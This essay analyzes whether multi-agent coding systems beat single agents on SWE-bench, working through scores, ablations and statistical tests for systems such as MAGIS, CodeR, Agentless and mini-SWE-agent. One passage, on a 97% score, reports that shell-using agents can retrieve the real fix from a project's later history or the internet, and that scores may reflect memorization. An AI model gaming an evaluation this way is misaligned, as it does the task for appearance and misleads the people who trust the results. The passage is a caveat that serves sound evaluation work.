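OpenHands lets one agent delegate to another. Its CodeAct agent passes web tasks to a browsing agent, and this barely lowered the score on WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks. With GPT-4o, the browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks when it got them directly and 14.5% when CodeAct passed them on. But CodeAct was passing on complete tasks, which are much easier to describe in a message than a half-finished diagnosis.

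OpenHands' scores on SWE-bench rose quickly:

| Date | Backbone model | Set | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, CodeAct 1.8 | GPT-4o | Lite | 22.0% |
| 2024, CodeAct 1.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | Lite | 26.0% |
| November 2024, CodeAct 2.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | Lite | 41.7% |
| November 2024, CodeAct 2.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | Verified | 53% |
| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 60.6% |

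The first row counts against the single-agent case. MASAI, which uses five agents, reported 28.33% on Lite with GPT-4o, resolving 19 more issues than OpenHands. The gap is a little under two standard errors. Role-split systems seemed to be ahead with the models of mid-2024.

By November, a single agent had narrowly overtaken MarsCode Agent. In *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, Neubig and Wang (2024) describe a "strong single agent" that scored 41.7% on Lite, seven issues above MarsCode Agent's 39.33%. They credit a new model, fixes that made it easier to move between directories, and function calling, in which the model names a tool and its inputs in a structured form. They don't say how much each contributed. The new model probably contributed most, given what Anthropic achieved with the same model and a very small scaffold.

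The April 2025 score is for one attempt per issue (Wang 2025, *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*). All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, says the model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Making five attempts and using a second model to pick the best patch raised the score to 66.4%.

### Anthropic's two tools

Anthropic published its own scaffold for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, aiming to leave as much control as possible to the model. The scaffold has a prompt and two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The prompt suggests an approach but doesn't require the model to follow it, and the run continues until the model ends it or fills its 200,000-token context window. With this scaffold, the model resolved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, against a previous best of 45%.

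Anthropic put a lot of work into each of its few tools. It tested the tool descriptions on many tasks and rewrote them wherever a model misunderstood. When the model lost track of which directory it was in, Anthropic changed the editing tool to require full file paths. It also tried several ways to specify an edit, and the most reliable was for the model to quote the old text and supply the new. The tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once. MarsCode Agent's developers had chosen a similar format, but their tool accepts the closest match.

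Anthropic built on SWE-agent's code, and other teams built on Anthropic's scaffold. Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, found that OpenHands used Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added a system message, so OpenHands' 53% and Anthropic's 49% come from nearly the same design. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes another copy of Anthropic's scaffold. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the repairs and OpenAI's o1 to combine the results of several attempts, and it reached 65.4%.

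More elaborate scaffolds had trouble beating this baseline. Vibe Kanban, which makes a coding tool, reported that most agents built on Claude 4, including its own, did no better than Anthropic's simple one. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the score hardly changed after Verdent removed all of its advanced tools, leaving only a shell and basic reading, writing and editing. These companies sell elaborate agents, so they had no reason to understate the value of their own tools.

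Verdent attributes these results to the benchmark, which it considers too simple to reward good tools. Vibe Kanban attributes them to training, since Anthropic had trained Claude to use the shell. If Vibe Kanban is right, a single loop with a shell does well partly because the model was trained to work in one, while a role-split system puts the same model in an arrangement it wasn't trained for. That would still be a good reason to build a single agent, but it wouldn't show that the design is better in itself.

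### mini-SWE-agent: a shell and a list of messages

In 2025 the SWE-agent team dropped most of its own interface in mini-SWE-agent. According to the project page, the agent is 100 lines of Python, plus about 100 more for the environment, the model connection and the startup script. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts about 9,000 lines, presumably for the whole package.

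mini-SWE-agent has only the shell, with no search commands, file viewer or special editor. Each step adds the command and its output to the end of one list of messages. The team writes in its project description that the special tools it emphasized in 2024 are largely unnecessary now that models are more capable. The design is close to that of the plain-shell agent that resolved 11% of Lite with GPT-4 Turbo. By July 2025, mini-SWE-agent had reached 65% on Verified, according to the SWE-bench site.

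The SWE-bench team and Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, have both run it on many models. Willison reproduces the SWE-bench team's February 2026 results, and Vals AI kept its Verified results up to date until September 2026.

| Backbone model | SWE-bench team | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 78.2% |
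| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 97.0% |

The same model in the same scaffold can score three points apart in the two groups, partly because of differences in settings. For example, version 2 of mini-SWE-agent gets its commands through the model's tool-calling interface, while version 1 read them from the model's text, and the SWE-bench site warns that scores from the two may not be comparable. When Epoch AI upgraded its own simple loop, its test environments and its token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly.

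Vals AI also ran two of the models in commercial coding tools. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), makes a similar comparison on that harder benchmark. Its small scaffold, Terminus-2, also gives the model only a command line.

| Backbone model | Benchmark | Small scaffold | Commercial scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 88.6% | Claude Code, 85.8% |
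| GPT-5.5 | Verified | 82.6% | Codex, 76.4%; Factory, 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Pro | 50.5% | Codex, 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Pro | 38.3% | Codex, 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Pro | 37.4% | Codex, 52.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, scores higher with both models. With Opus 4.8 it leads by 2.8 points, which is no more than the difference between two groups' runs of the same scaffold. With GPT-5.5 it leads Codex by about 6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. But it also cost about twice as much per issue as Codex ($1.36 against $0.65), so the lead may simply come from longer runs.

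The result is reversed on Pro, where the weaker models gain most from Codex. Codex is OpenAI's own tool, so its commands probably match what the GPT models were trained on. These gaps show that the scaffold still matters for some models, but they aren't evidence for splitting roles, because Codex doesn't divide a repair among locating, editing and testing agents as the 2024 systems did.

The 97% score is more suspect than the others. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged seriously flawed. It may have guessed some of the fixes, but it more likely memorized them. It may also have looked some up. CAIS found that agents with free use of the shell, in scaffolds such as mini-SWE-agent, can find the real fix in the project's later history or on the internet unless the evaluator blocks them. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark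 because scores are too close to the ceiling. The 2025 scores, around 65% to 77%, are better evidence of what one agent with a shell can do, although memorization may have inflated those too.

### Cognition's argument for one shared history

These scores show that single agents can do well, but they don't explain why several agents might do worse. The best-known explanation came from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Yan (2025), in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, published on 12 June, argues roughly as follows:

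1. Every action settles questions that nobody wrote down. An agent that edits a function also decides on a style, on which unusual cases to handle and on what the issue really means.
2. A message leaves most of these decisions out. Copying the original task to every agent doesn't solve this, because its meaning may depend on an earlier conversation or on files that only the first agent opened. Agents therefore need one another's full histories.
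3. Full histories are still not enough when agents work at the same time, since neither can see what the other is deciding.
4. Conflicting decisions produce bad work, and some agent has to put the pieces together at the end.
5. Human engineers would talk the conflict through, but the models of 2025 could not do so reliably.

Yan gives the example of two agents building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. If they get only short instructions, the first may produce scenery from Super Mario Bros. Even if they get the full history and understand the job, they may choose different visual styles. He concludes that developers should by default rule out designs in which agents lack this shared knowledge. The simplest design that meets this rule is one agent with one continuous history.

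The argument rests on Cognition's experience, and Yan gives no measurements. His example closest to program repair is a practice from 2024, when many models were bad at producing edits, so developers had a large model describe a change and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions, and most tools later used one model for both steps.

The premises apply unevenly to the systems that competed on SWE-bench. The third and fourth are about agents that write at the same time. Of the role-split systems, MAGIS comes closest to this, since its Developers can work in parallel, but nearly all its successful patches changed a single file. In CodeR only one agent edits the code, so edits can't conflict. The second premise does apply to CodeR, because its Editor works from reports, which can leave out a detail that matters, as in the Django login example.

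The second premise also creates a dilemma for role-splitting. According to jxnl.co (2025), Cognition's position that September was that a sub-agent should see everything the main agent saw and did. But one of the main reasons for using separate agents was to keep each prompt short and clean. If the Editor gets a summary, it may miss something important, and if it gets the full history, its prompt is no longer short.

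### What Anthropic and Cognition said next

Anthropic published a post about a multi-agent research system the day after Yan's, and many readers saw the two as opposed. According to quotations on a forum run by Arize, an AI monitoring company, Anthropic found that multi-agent systems work best on tasks that split into many parallel parts, exceed a single context window or involve many complex tools. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many. Anthropic also considered most coding tasks a poor fit for multi-agent systems because fewer of their parts can be done in parallel. SWE-bench issues match that description well, since they usually require only a small change in one file.

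Yan revised his advice in *Multi-Agents* (April 2026). He still rejects groups of agents that all write code in parallel, but he now supports extra agents that search, advise or review, as long as one agent makes the changes. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction with a trial feature that lets its smaller models call its larger ones for advice.

The revision goes further than Yan admits. Cognition has one agent write code and another review it, and the pair works best when they share no context beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 principle that agents should share full histories. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per Devin pull request, about 58% of them severe. He doesn't say how many bugs a single agent would find by rereading its own work, or how many of the reports are false alarms. MAGIS had given each Developer a separate reviewer two years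 earlier, for much the same reason.

### When the history gets too long

Yan's explanation for the reviewer's success is also the strongest objection to a single agent. After hours of work, an agent's history is full of material it no longer needs. Models tend to do worse on long inputs, a problem called context rot, so the agent performs worst at the end, when it should be checking its patch.

SWE-agent's own ablation supports this a little. The agent resolved 54 issues when the program cut all but the last five outputs to one line each, and 45 when the model saw the full history. The best single agent of early 2024 therefore didn't use a full history. But the ablation also shows that a program can remove clutter without adding an agent.

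Cutting old outputs is the simplest kind of context compaction, which means shortening an agent's history so it can keep working. Yan's 2025 post describes a more ambitious kind, in which a second model condenses the history into its main events and decisions. Cognition trained a small model for this, and Yan warns that it is hard to get right. OpenHands' developers published their own method, context condensation, in an April 2025 post cited in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025).

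Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, objects that using a separate model to compress the history already makes a system multi-agent. He has a point, because the summary is a kind of hand-off and can lose the same details. But the history needs compressing only when it gets too long, while a role-split system hands off at every stage, even on an easy bug. The agent that continues after compression also keeps its job and tools, so it can reopen a file if the summary left something out. An editing agent with search tools could do the same, but it would first have to recognize that something might be missing.

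The other reply is that context windows have grown. In 2024, SWE-agent's developers ruled out some models, such as Llama 3 with its 8,000-token window, because their windows were too small. GPT-4 Turbo had a window of 128,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus had 200,000. Anthropic's late-2024 scaffold also had 200,000, so window size alone can't explain the higher scores. Anthropic noticed that the new model corrected itself more often and tried different solutions instead of repeating one mistake, which makes failed attempts in the history less harmful. Some runs took more than 100 turns, and a few still ran out of context.

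The objection is now much weaker for bugs of the size found in SWE-bench. SWE-agent's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, and mini-SWE-agent, which never trims its history, resolved about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified with the best models of 2025. The objection is still serious for jobs that take hours or days, which SWE-bench doesn't test.

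## Do the role-split papers' own experiments show that the roles helped?

The good results of later single agents with stronger models don't show whether separate roles helped GPT-4 in 2024. The direct test is to run the same model with the same tools, information and budget, once as several agents and once as a single agent. None of the MAGIS, CodeR and MarsCode Agent papers reports such a test. The MAGIS and CodeR papers include ablations, though, and all three papers compare their systems with others, so the published numbers can still help narrow down where the gains came from.

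### MAGIS against a single prompt

MAGIS resolved 80 of 574 issues, eight times as many as the 10 resolved by GPT-4 answering one prompt, with no tools and no second attempt. This compares a complete scaffold with no scaffold, so the gain could come from any part of MAGIS, including parts unrelated to roles.

A single agent can produce a similar multiple. In a table compiled for the CodeR paper, GPT-4 resolves 8 of the 300 Lite issues when it writes a patch from files retrieved by a search. SWE-agent, a single agent, resolves 54, nearly seven times as many.

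Much of MAGIS's gain seems to come from how it produces patches. Git rejects a patch whose line numbers or surrounding lines don't match the file, and a rejected patch counts as a failure. GPT-4 had to write its patches in full, and only 13.24% of them applied. In MAGIS, the model writes only the replacement lines and Git generates the patch, so 97.39% applied.

The published percentages convert into these counts:

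| System | Hints | Patches that applied | Issues resolved | Success rate among applied patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | No | 76 | 10 | 13.2% |
| MAGIS | Yes | 559 | 80 | 14.3% |
| MAGIS | No | 541 | 59 | 10.9% |
| MAGIS without QA Engineer | Yes | 532 | 61 | 11.5% |
| MAGIS without QA Engineer | No | 528 | 50 | 9.5% |

The resolved rate is the share of patches that apply multiplied by the success rate among them. MAGIS had 7.4 times as many patches that applied as GPT-4, and each was about 1.09 times as likely to be correct, so nearly all of the eightfold gain came from more patches applying. GPT-4 had no hints, and when MAGIS also ran without them, its applied patches succeeded slightly less often than GPT-4's. This difference means little, because GPT-4's rate is based on 76 patches and has a standard error of about 4 points.

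This arithmetic probably makes GPT-4 look better than it is. A short patch is easier to type correctly, and an issue that needs only a short fix tends to be easier to solve. The developers' own fix changed an average of 9.5 lines for the issues MAGIS resolved and 42.8 lines for those where its patch applied but failed. GPT-4's 76 valid patches may therefore come mostly from easy issues.

GPT-4 with a program to build its patches would have resolved about 76 issues in total if the other 498 had been just as easy, but the total would have stayed at 10 if it could resolve none of them. Claude 2's results give a rough estimate between these two totals. About half of its single-prompt patches applied, and about 10% of those succeeded. At that rate, a model whose patches always applied would resolve about 57 issues, close to the 59 that MAGIS resolved without hints. This is only a guess because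 Claude 2 is a different model, but it suggests that a better patch format alone could explain most of the gain.

Without hints or the QA Engineer, the system in *MAGIS* still scores five times as high as GPT-4, which the paper cites as evidence that the remaining agents help. But Git still builds the patch in that version. Crediting the other agents would require testing a version in which one agent names the lines to change, rewrites them and leaves the patch to Git, and *MAGIS* did not run that test.

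Chen and colleagues also compared earlier systems in which the model types the patch with those in which it edits the files and a program computes the patch. They found that editing generally worked better. AutoCodeRover is an exception, since its model types patches but it resolved 57 Lite issues, three more than SWE-agent.

### The evidence for MAGIS's planning and line-finding

*MAGIS* also measures parts of the process separately, including planning. GPT-4 scored the Manager's task descriptions from 1 to 5 by how well they matched the developers' fix. Most scored 3 or more, and issues were resolved more often when the description scored 4 or 5. But an easy issue makes both a good description and a correct patch more likely. *MAGIS* also didn't score the original issue text, so we can't tell whether the Manager's rewriting added anything.

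The MAGIS paper assessed line-finding with the coverage measure from its authors' earlier study, which is the share of the lines in the developers' fix that the system also changed. MAGIS often came close to full coverage, far more often than the single-prompt models. However, the measure has no penalty for changing too much, so a patch that replaced a whole file would get full coverage. MAGIS's unresolved patches deleted 327 lines on average, compared with about 15 in the developers' fixes. A few extreme cases, including one deletion of 9,160 lines, must account for much of that average. Still, some of the high coverage may come from large edits rather than accurate ones.

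The MAGIS paper also argues that its system copes better than GPT-4 with fixes that touch several files. The regression coefficient for the number of files is −1.55 for MAGIS and −25.15 for GPT-4, but GPT-4's extreme value probably reflects its having only ten successes, as explained earlier. Claude 2 is a better comparison because it resolved more issues. Its coefficient from a single prompt is −1.47, so by this measure extra files hurt MAGIS about as much as they hurt a single prompt without agents.

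### MAGIS against other agents

The MAGIS paper compares its system with agents on Lite. MAGIS beat SWE-agent only when it was given hints. Without them, it scored about the same as AutoCodeRover, which averaged 16.11% over three runs.

Which MAGIS score to compare with SWE-agent's depends on whether SWE-agent had hints, and *MAGIS* doesn't report that. It probably didn't, because it came from the group that built SWE-bench, and that group had left hints out of its own earlier experiments. If SWE-agent had no hints, the fair comparison is 50 issues for MAGIS against 54 for SWE-agent, so the role-split system has no lead. *MAGIS* also doesn't report whether the Lite runs received the correct files, as the main run did. If they did, MAGIS had help locating the bugs and SWE-agent didn't.

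The scores on the larger set support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent, which had to find the files itself, resolved 12.5% of the full benchmark. MAGIS, which was given the files but no hints, resolved 10.28% of its 574 issues. The two systems were tested on different sets of issues, possibly with different versions of GPT-4, and the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so this isn't evidence that SWE-agent was better. But a team of agents that multiplied GPT-4's ability should have scored well above SWE-agent, especially when it was given the files.

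MAGIS also resolved 21 of the 140 issues that both it and Cognition's Devin had attempted, while Devin resolved 18, a difference too small to mean much. The MAGIS paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since nobody outside Cognition knew which model Devin used and Devin had the whole project to search. It reports that MAGIS was much faster, averaging under five minutes per issue, while 72% of Devin's successes took more than ten.

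### What the QA Engineer added

The best evidence in any of the three papers that a role helped is the MAGIS ablation that removes the QA Engineer. The researchers ran it in four settings.

| Issues | Hints | Resolved with QA | Resolved without QA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 574 from the full set | Yes | 80 (13.94%) | 61 (10.63%) | 19 issues, 3.31 points |
| 574 from the full set | No | 59 (10.28%) | 50 (8.71%) | 9 issues, 1.57 points |
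| 300 from Lite | Yes | 76 (25.33%) | 70 (23.33%) | 6 issues, 2.00 points |
| 300 from Lite | No | 50 (16.67%) | 48 (16.00%) | 2 issues, 0.67 points |

*MAGIS* swaps the two gains on the larger set in its text, reporting the bigger one for the setting without hints. The table above follows the paper's results table.

MAGIS did better with the QA Engineer in every setting, but only the 19-issue gain is large enough to take seriously by itself. The totals of 80 and 61 resolved issues differ by about 1.7 standard errors if treated as independent samples, but the earlier coin-toss test is more suitable because both versions attempted the same issues. If they resolved about 30 or more of the same issues, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. I expect at least that much overlap between two versions of one system, so the gain is probably real.

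Part of the gain came from more patches applying, 559 with review against 532 without. At the success rate of the version without review, those 27 extra patches would add only about three successes, so the rest of the gain must come from better patches.

This still doesn't show that the reviewer had to be a separate agent. Removing the QA Engineer also removes the Developer's chance to try again, because only a rejection starts another round. The ablation therefore compares one attempt with several attempts guided by comments. A Developer that reread and revised its own change, with the same limit on rounds, might have gained as much, or it might have gained less if a model tends to approve work that it has just explained to itself. The paper doesn't report this experiment, which would take few resources and would test one of the better arguments for separate roles.

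Even in its best setting, the reviewer added fewer issues than hints did (21 on the larger set and 26 on Lite).

### CodeR's lead over SWE-agent

CodeR's result is stronger and needs an explanation, because its 31-issue lead over SWE-agent is too large to attribute to chance and hardly shrank under stricter tests. Chen and colleagues evaluated both systems' patches in their own environment and found a lead of 82 issues to 50.

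CodeR spent somewhat more to get there:

| | SWE-agent | CodeR |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests per issue | 21.55 | 30.39 |
| Tokens per issue | 245,000 | 299,000 |
| Cost per issue | $2.51 | $3.09 |
| Cost per resolved issue | $13.94 | $10.91 |

CodeR's spending limit was twice SWE-agent's, but I doubt this explains much of the gap, because SWE-agent's successful runs were usually short. CodeR also cost less per resolved issue, so it didn't resolve more issues simply by running longer.

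Chen and colleagues interpret CodeR's lead over SWE-agent as proof that their roles and actions work and that planning ahead beats deciding each step as it comes. But besides its roles and plan, CodeR also has extra search commands, fault localization, a tool that fetches similar issues and, probably, ready-made test commands. The lead is good evidence that the whole package helps, but weak evidence for any one part of it.

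### CodeR's ablation on 50 issues

To separate the parts, Chen and colleagues ran two reduced versions of CodeR on 50 issues drawn at random from Lite.

| Version | Resolved | Requests per issue | Tokens per issue | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CodeR | 11 (22%) | 30.40 | 295,000 | $3.09 |
| No separate agents and no task graph | 5 (10%) | 18.46 | 200,000 | $2.05 |
| No fault localization | 7 (14%) | 29.98 | 309,000 | $3.19 |

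Removing the agents and the task graph cut the score from 22% to 10%. Chen and colleagues conclude that roles modelled on those in a company are very useful for repair. The difference is only six issues, though, so it is less impressive than the percentages make it seem.

If the two versions' 16 successes were divided at random between two groups of 50 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur about 17% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually require 5% or less to call a difference statistically significant.

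Fisher's test treats the groups as separate sets of issues, and here both versions worked on the same 50. A paired test can be more sensitive, but the result depends on how many issues both versions resolved, which Chen and colleagues didn't publish. The possibilities are:

| Issues both resolved | Only full CodeR | Only the reduced version | Probability of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
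| 5 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0 | 11 | 5 | 21% |

In the best case for full CodeR, it resolved every issue that the reduced version did, plus six more. If the two versions were equally good, all six would favor the same version about 3% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence that the full version is better. But if the reduced version resolved just one issue that full CodeR missed, the split would be seven to one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. At least one such issue seems likely, because language models' results vary between runs.

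This version removed the task graph as well as the roles, so even a firm result would not have isolated the effect of the roles. The whole loss might come from losing the plan, since Chen and colleagues didn't try enforcing the same plan on a single agent.

The reduced version also did much less work, making 39% fewer requests and costing a third less. Perhaps a single agent stops too early and the separate stages prevent this, in which case the extra work is part of how the design helps. But a program could also keep a single agent working, for example by refusing a patch until the agent has run the tests. Without a comparison at equal effort, we can't tell whether the agents or the additional attempts helped.

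Fault localization makes it harder to isolate the effect of the roles. Removing it while keeping all the roles lost four issues, two-thirds as many as removing the agents and the graph. The tool depends on the Reproducer's failing test, and the main text of the CodeR paper doesn't describe the single agent that remained in the other ablation, so that agent may have lacked fault localization too. If so, the relevant comparison is between 7 issues resolved with the roles and plan and 5 without them. The four-issue loss is also uncertain. Even if the full system resolved every issue that the version without fault localization did, chance alone would produce a four-issue difference one time in eight.

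CodeR's roles may still have helped. The data are compatible with a true gain of 12 percentage points as well as with no gain. Running the reduced version on all 300 issues would have cost about $600 and done much to settle which was right, at least for the roles and plan together.

### MarsCode Agent's missing ablation

Liu and colleagues report no ablation of MarsCode Agent. They give only the overall score, the search accuracy, and the results for the two repair routes (32 of 84 issues on the dynamic route and 70 of 216 on the static one).

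These results allow a rough estimate of what the dynamic route's Reproducer, Programmer and Tester added. If the Planner had sent equally hard issues down both routes, the static route, which resolved 32.4% of its issues, would have resolved about 27 of the 84 dynamic issues. The three agents would then have added about five, raising the system's total from 97 to 102. The gain would be larger if the dynamic issues were harder, and smaller or even negative if they were easier. Measuring it would require running both routes on the same issues.

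Even that would not isolate the effect of the roles, because only the dynamic route runs the code. A single agent with the same isolated environment could write a reproduction script, edit the code and rerun the script in one history.

The MarsCode Agent paper compares its system with rivals mostly on search. Its agents found the right file for 88.3% of issues, more than any rival that Liu and colleagues mention. Aide, the leading system on Lite at the time, found it for only 78% but resolved 43% of the issues, nine points more than MarsCode Agent. If both teams measured file-finding in the same way, Aide didn't lead because of better search, and Liu and colleagues' strongest result does little to explain why one system resolves more issues than another.

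### Can an ablation be fair to a role-split system?

A defender of these systems could object that the ablations can't isolate the effect of the roles. CodeR's roles and tools were designed together, and the roles were meant partly to shorten each agent's list of actions. If you remove the agents and keep the actions, the remaining agent faces the full list. If you remove most of the actions as well, you can't tell which removal lowered the score. Either way, you are testing a broken CodeR instead of a system designed to work as a single agent.

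I think this objection is right about the ablation, but it doesn't support the claim that roles caused the gain. If weakening the single agent made the comparison unfair, then beating it by six issues is weak evidence for the roles. SWE-agent is a properly designed single agent, but it lacks CodeR's extra tools. If the objection is right, the papers therefore have no fair comparison to show whether the roles helped.

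A fair test would need a single agent that its builders had tried to make good, with access to everything the role-split system has. It would also need to separate the plan from the agents, which takes four versions:

| | The model chooses the order of work | The program enforces the order |
|---|---|---|
| One history | An ordinary single agent | One agent led through fixed stages |
| Separate histories | Agents that call one another as needed | A system like CodeR |

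The two versions with an enforced order differ only in whether the stages share a history, so comparing them measures what separate agents add. Comparing the two versions with one history measures what the plan adds. Leading a single agent through fixed stages also addresses the concern about long lists of actions, because the program can offer it only the tools for the current stage.

All four versions should use the same backbone model, test commands and spending limit. They should also have the same limit on attempts, or the test would repeat the problem with MAGIS's QA Engineer. Prompts are harder to equalize, since a team tends to polish the design it believes in. Supporters of each design could tune their own version on a separate set of issues before the real test.

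Like the SWE-bench team's comparison of models in mini-SWE-agent, the test could set the sampling temperature to zero where the model allows it and give each change to the set-up a version number.

Each version should run more than once, because results vary between runs. AutoCodeRover resolved an average of 48 Lite issues per run but 67 in at least one of three runs, so a typical run missed about 19 issues that another run resolved. With that much variation, a difference of six issues between two single runs on a small sample is hard to trust.

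The test also needs far more than 50 issues. If two versions attempt the same n issues and disagree on D of them, meaning that only one version resolves the issue, the standard error of the difference in their scores is roughly √D / n. Suppose they disagree on a fifth of the issues. With 50 issues, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, so even a 12-point gain falls just short of two standard errors. With 300 issues, the standard error is 2.6 points, so a gain of a little over five points is detectable. Detecting a three-point gain, about what MAGIS gained from its QA Engineer in its best setting, would take roughly 900 issues.

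## How much of the gain comes from search tools, test running and repeated attempts?

The MAGIS, CodeR and MarsCode Agent developers didn't run a test like that, but others built systems with many of the same parts and no team of agents. If those systems score as well, the shared parts may explain the gains. Earlier results already suggested that these parts matter. CodeR lost four of its 11 successes in a small ablation without fault localization, and SWE-agent resolved 21 more issues on Lite with better commands. The most useful comparison is with Agentless, whose developers asked whether repair needs agents.

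### Agentless keeps the stages and drops the agents

*Agentless* gives three reasons to distrust agents built on the models of 2024. Models misuse tools that aren't designed very carefully. An agent may take 30 or 40 turns on an issue and can go wrong at any of them. Models are also bad at recognizing misleading information, so one early mistake can spoil every later step. In its system, the program therefore decides each next step, and the model only answers the questions it gets.

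The program locates the code in three steps:

1. It shows the model the project's file tree and asks for suspicious files. It also searches for code whose meaning resembles the issue text, combines the two lists and keeps three files.
2. It shows the headings of the classes and functions in those files, and the model picks the ones worth reading.
3. It shows the full code of those parts, and the model names the places to edit. The program asks four times, which gives four sets of locations.

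For each of the four sets, the model receives the chosen code with ten lines on either side and writes ten patches, so every issue gets 40 candidates. Each patch consists of a piece of old code and its replacement, much as in MarsCode Agent.

The program then picks one patch in three rounds. First it runs the project's existing tests, leaving out any that the model predicts a correct fix would have to break, and keeps the patches with the fewest failures. Next it runs a test that reproduces the bug. The model writes up to 40 versions of this test from the issue text, and the program uses the most common one among those that trigger the bug in the old code. The program drops the patches that fail this test, unless they all fail. Finally, it ignores differences in layout and comments and submits the most common remaining patch.

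On the Django login bug, the reproduction test could verify that a login without a username makes no database query. A patch with the username check at the very top would pass this test but break the existing email login test, so the first round would remove it if any other candidate broke fewer tests.

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues (32.00%) at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. *Agentless* lists CodeR with GPT-4 at 85 issues (28.33%) and $3.34, slightly more than the $3.09 that CodeR's designers reported. Agentless's lead of 11 issues is about one standard error, so the two systems were about equally accurate, but Agentless cost about a fifth as much and used a quarter as many tokens.

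The difference in models probably matters little here, since SWE-agent resolved 54 Lite issues with GPT-4 and 55 with GPT-4o. In the same list, Agentless also resolved 12 more issues than the role-split system MASAI, which ran on GPT-4o too.

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 41 more Lite issues than SWE-agent, while CodeR's lead over SWE-agent with GPT-4 was 31. On Verified, Agentless resolved 194 issues and SWE-agent 116, again with the same model. So a system without a team of agents could beat SWE-agent by as much as CodeR did. CodeR's roles may still have helped, but its lead can be explained without them.

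MarsCode Agent resolved 118 issues on Lite, more than Agentless, but the gap is just under two standard errors, and ByteDance didn't name the model it used. Agentless was also weaker than the best commercial agents on issues that gave no clue about where the bug was, probably because an agent, even a single one, can keep searching when its first guess fails.

Fixed pipelines stayed in use after newer models replaced the ones they were designed for. PatchPilot, which extends Agentless, reached 41.33% on Lite and 64.6% on Verified, according to Martinez and Franch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, still uses existing tests, reproduction tests and a vote, as Agentless does. Its pipeline goes straight from choosing files to writing the fix, so that the model can use more of its reasoning on the fix.

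### Aider's map, tests and retries

Aider (2024), an interactive coding tool with no role team, resolved 79 of the 300 Lite issues (26.33%), six fewer than CodeR. The model can't search the project or run code itself. Aider gives it a map of the project's most relevant classes and functions, and the model requests the files it needs. After each edit, Aider checks the code for errors, runs the project's existing tests and reports any problems to the model.

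For the benchmark, Aider's developers added a simple retry rule. The program made up to six attempts, each from scratch, alternating between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus and stopping at the first patch that passed.

| Attempt | Model | Patches accepted | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 208 | 61 |
| 2 | Claude 3 Opus | 49 | 10 |
| 3–6 | Both in turn | 43 | 8 |
| Total | | 300 | 79 |

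The first attempt alone resolved more issues than SWE-agent did with the same model. Retries added up to 18 more, though the true gain may be a little smaller because some of the first patches that the program rejected could have been correct. Opus, the second model, contributed little, since GPT-4o alone with retries resolved 75 issues (25.0%).

The table also shows that the existing tests are weak evidence that a patch is correct. Aider accepted a patch for every issue, and 221 of the 300 were wrong. Existing tests can show that a patch broke something, but they already passed with the bug present, so they can't show that the bug is gone.

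### What better search contributes

*Agentless* counts a system's patch as correctly located if it changes every file, function or line that the developers' fix changed.

| System | Backbone model | Right file | Right function | Right lines | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 61.0% | 45.3% | 30.7% | 18.00% |
| CodeR | GPT-4 | 67.0% | 52.3% | 35.7% | 28.33% |
| Aider | GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus | 69.7% | 50.0% | 35.3% | 26.33% |
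| Agentless | GPT-4o | 69.7% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 32.00% |
| MarsCode Agent | Not stated | 79.7% | 58.0% | 42.7% | 39.33% |
| OpenCSG StarShip | GPT-4 | 90.0% | 61.7% | 39.0% | 23.67% |

CodeR, Aider and Agentless edited the right lines about equally often, although only CodeR has a separate agent for fault localization. CodeR located the right lines in about 15 more issues than SWE-agent with the same model, but resolved 31 more, so better search probably explains only part of its lead. OpenCSG StarShip, a commercial system, edited the right file in 90% of cases but still resolved fewer issues than CodeR.

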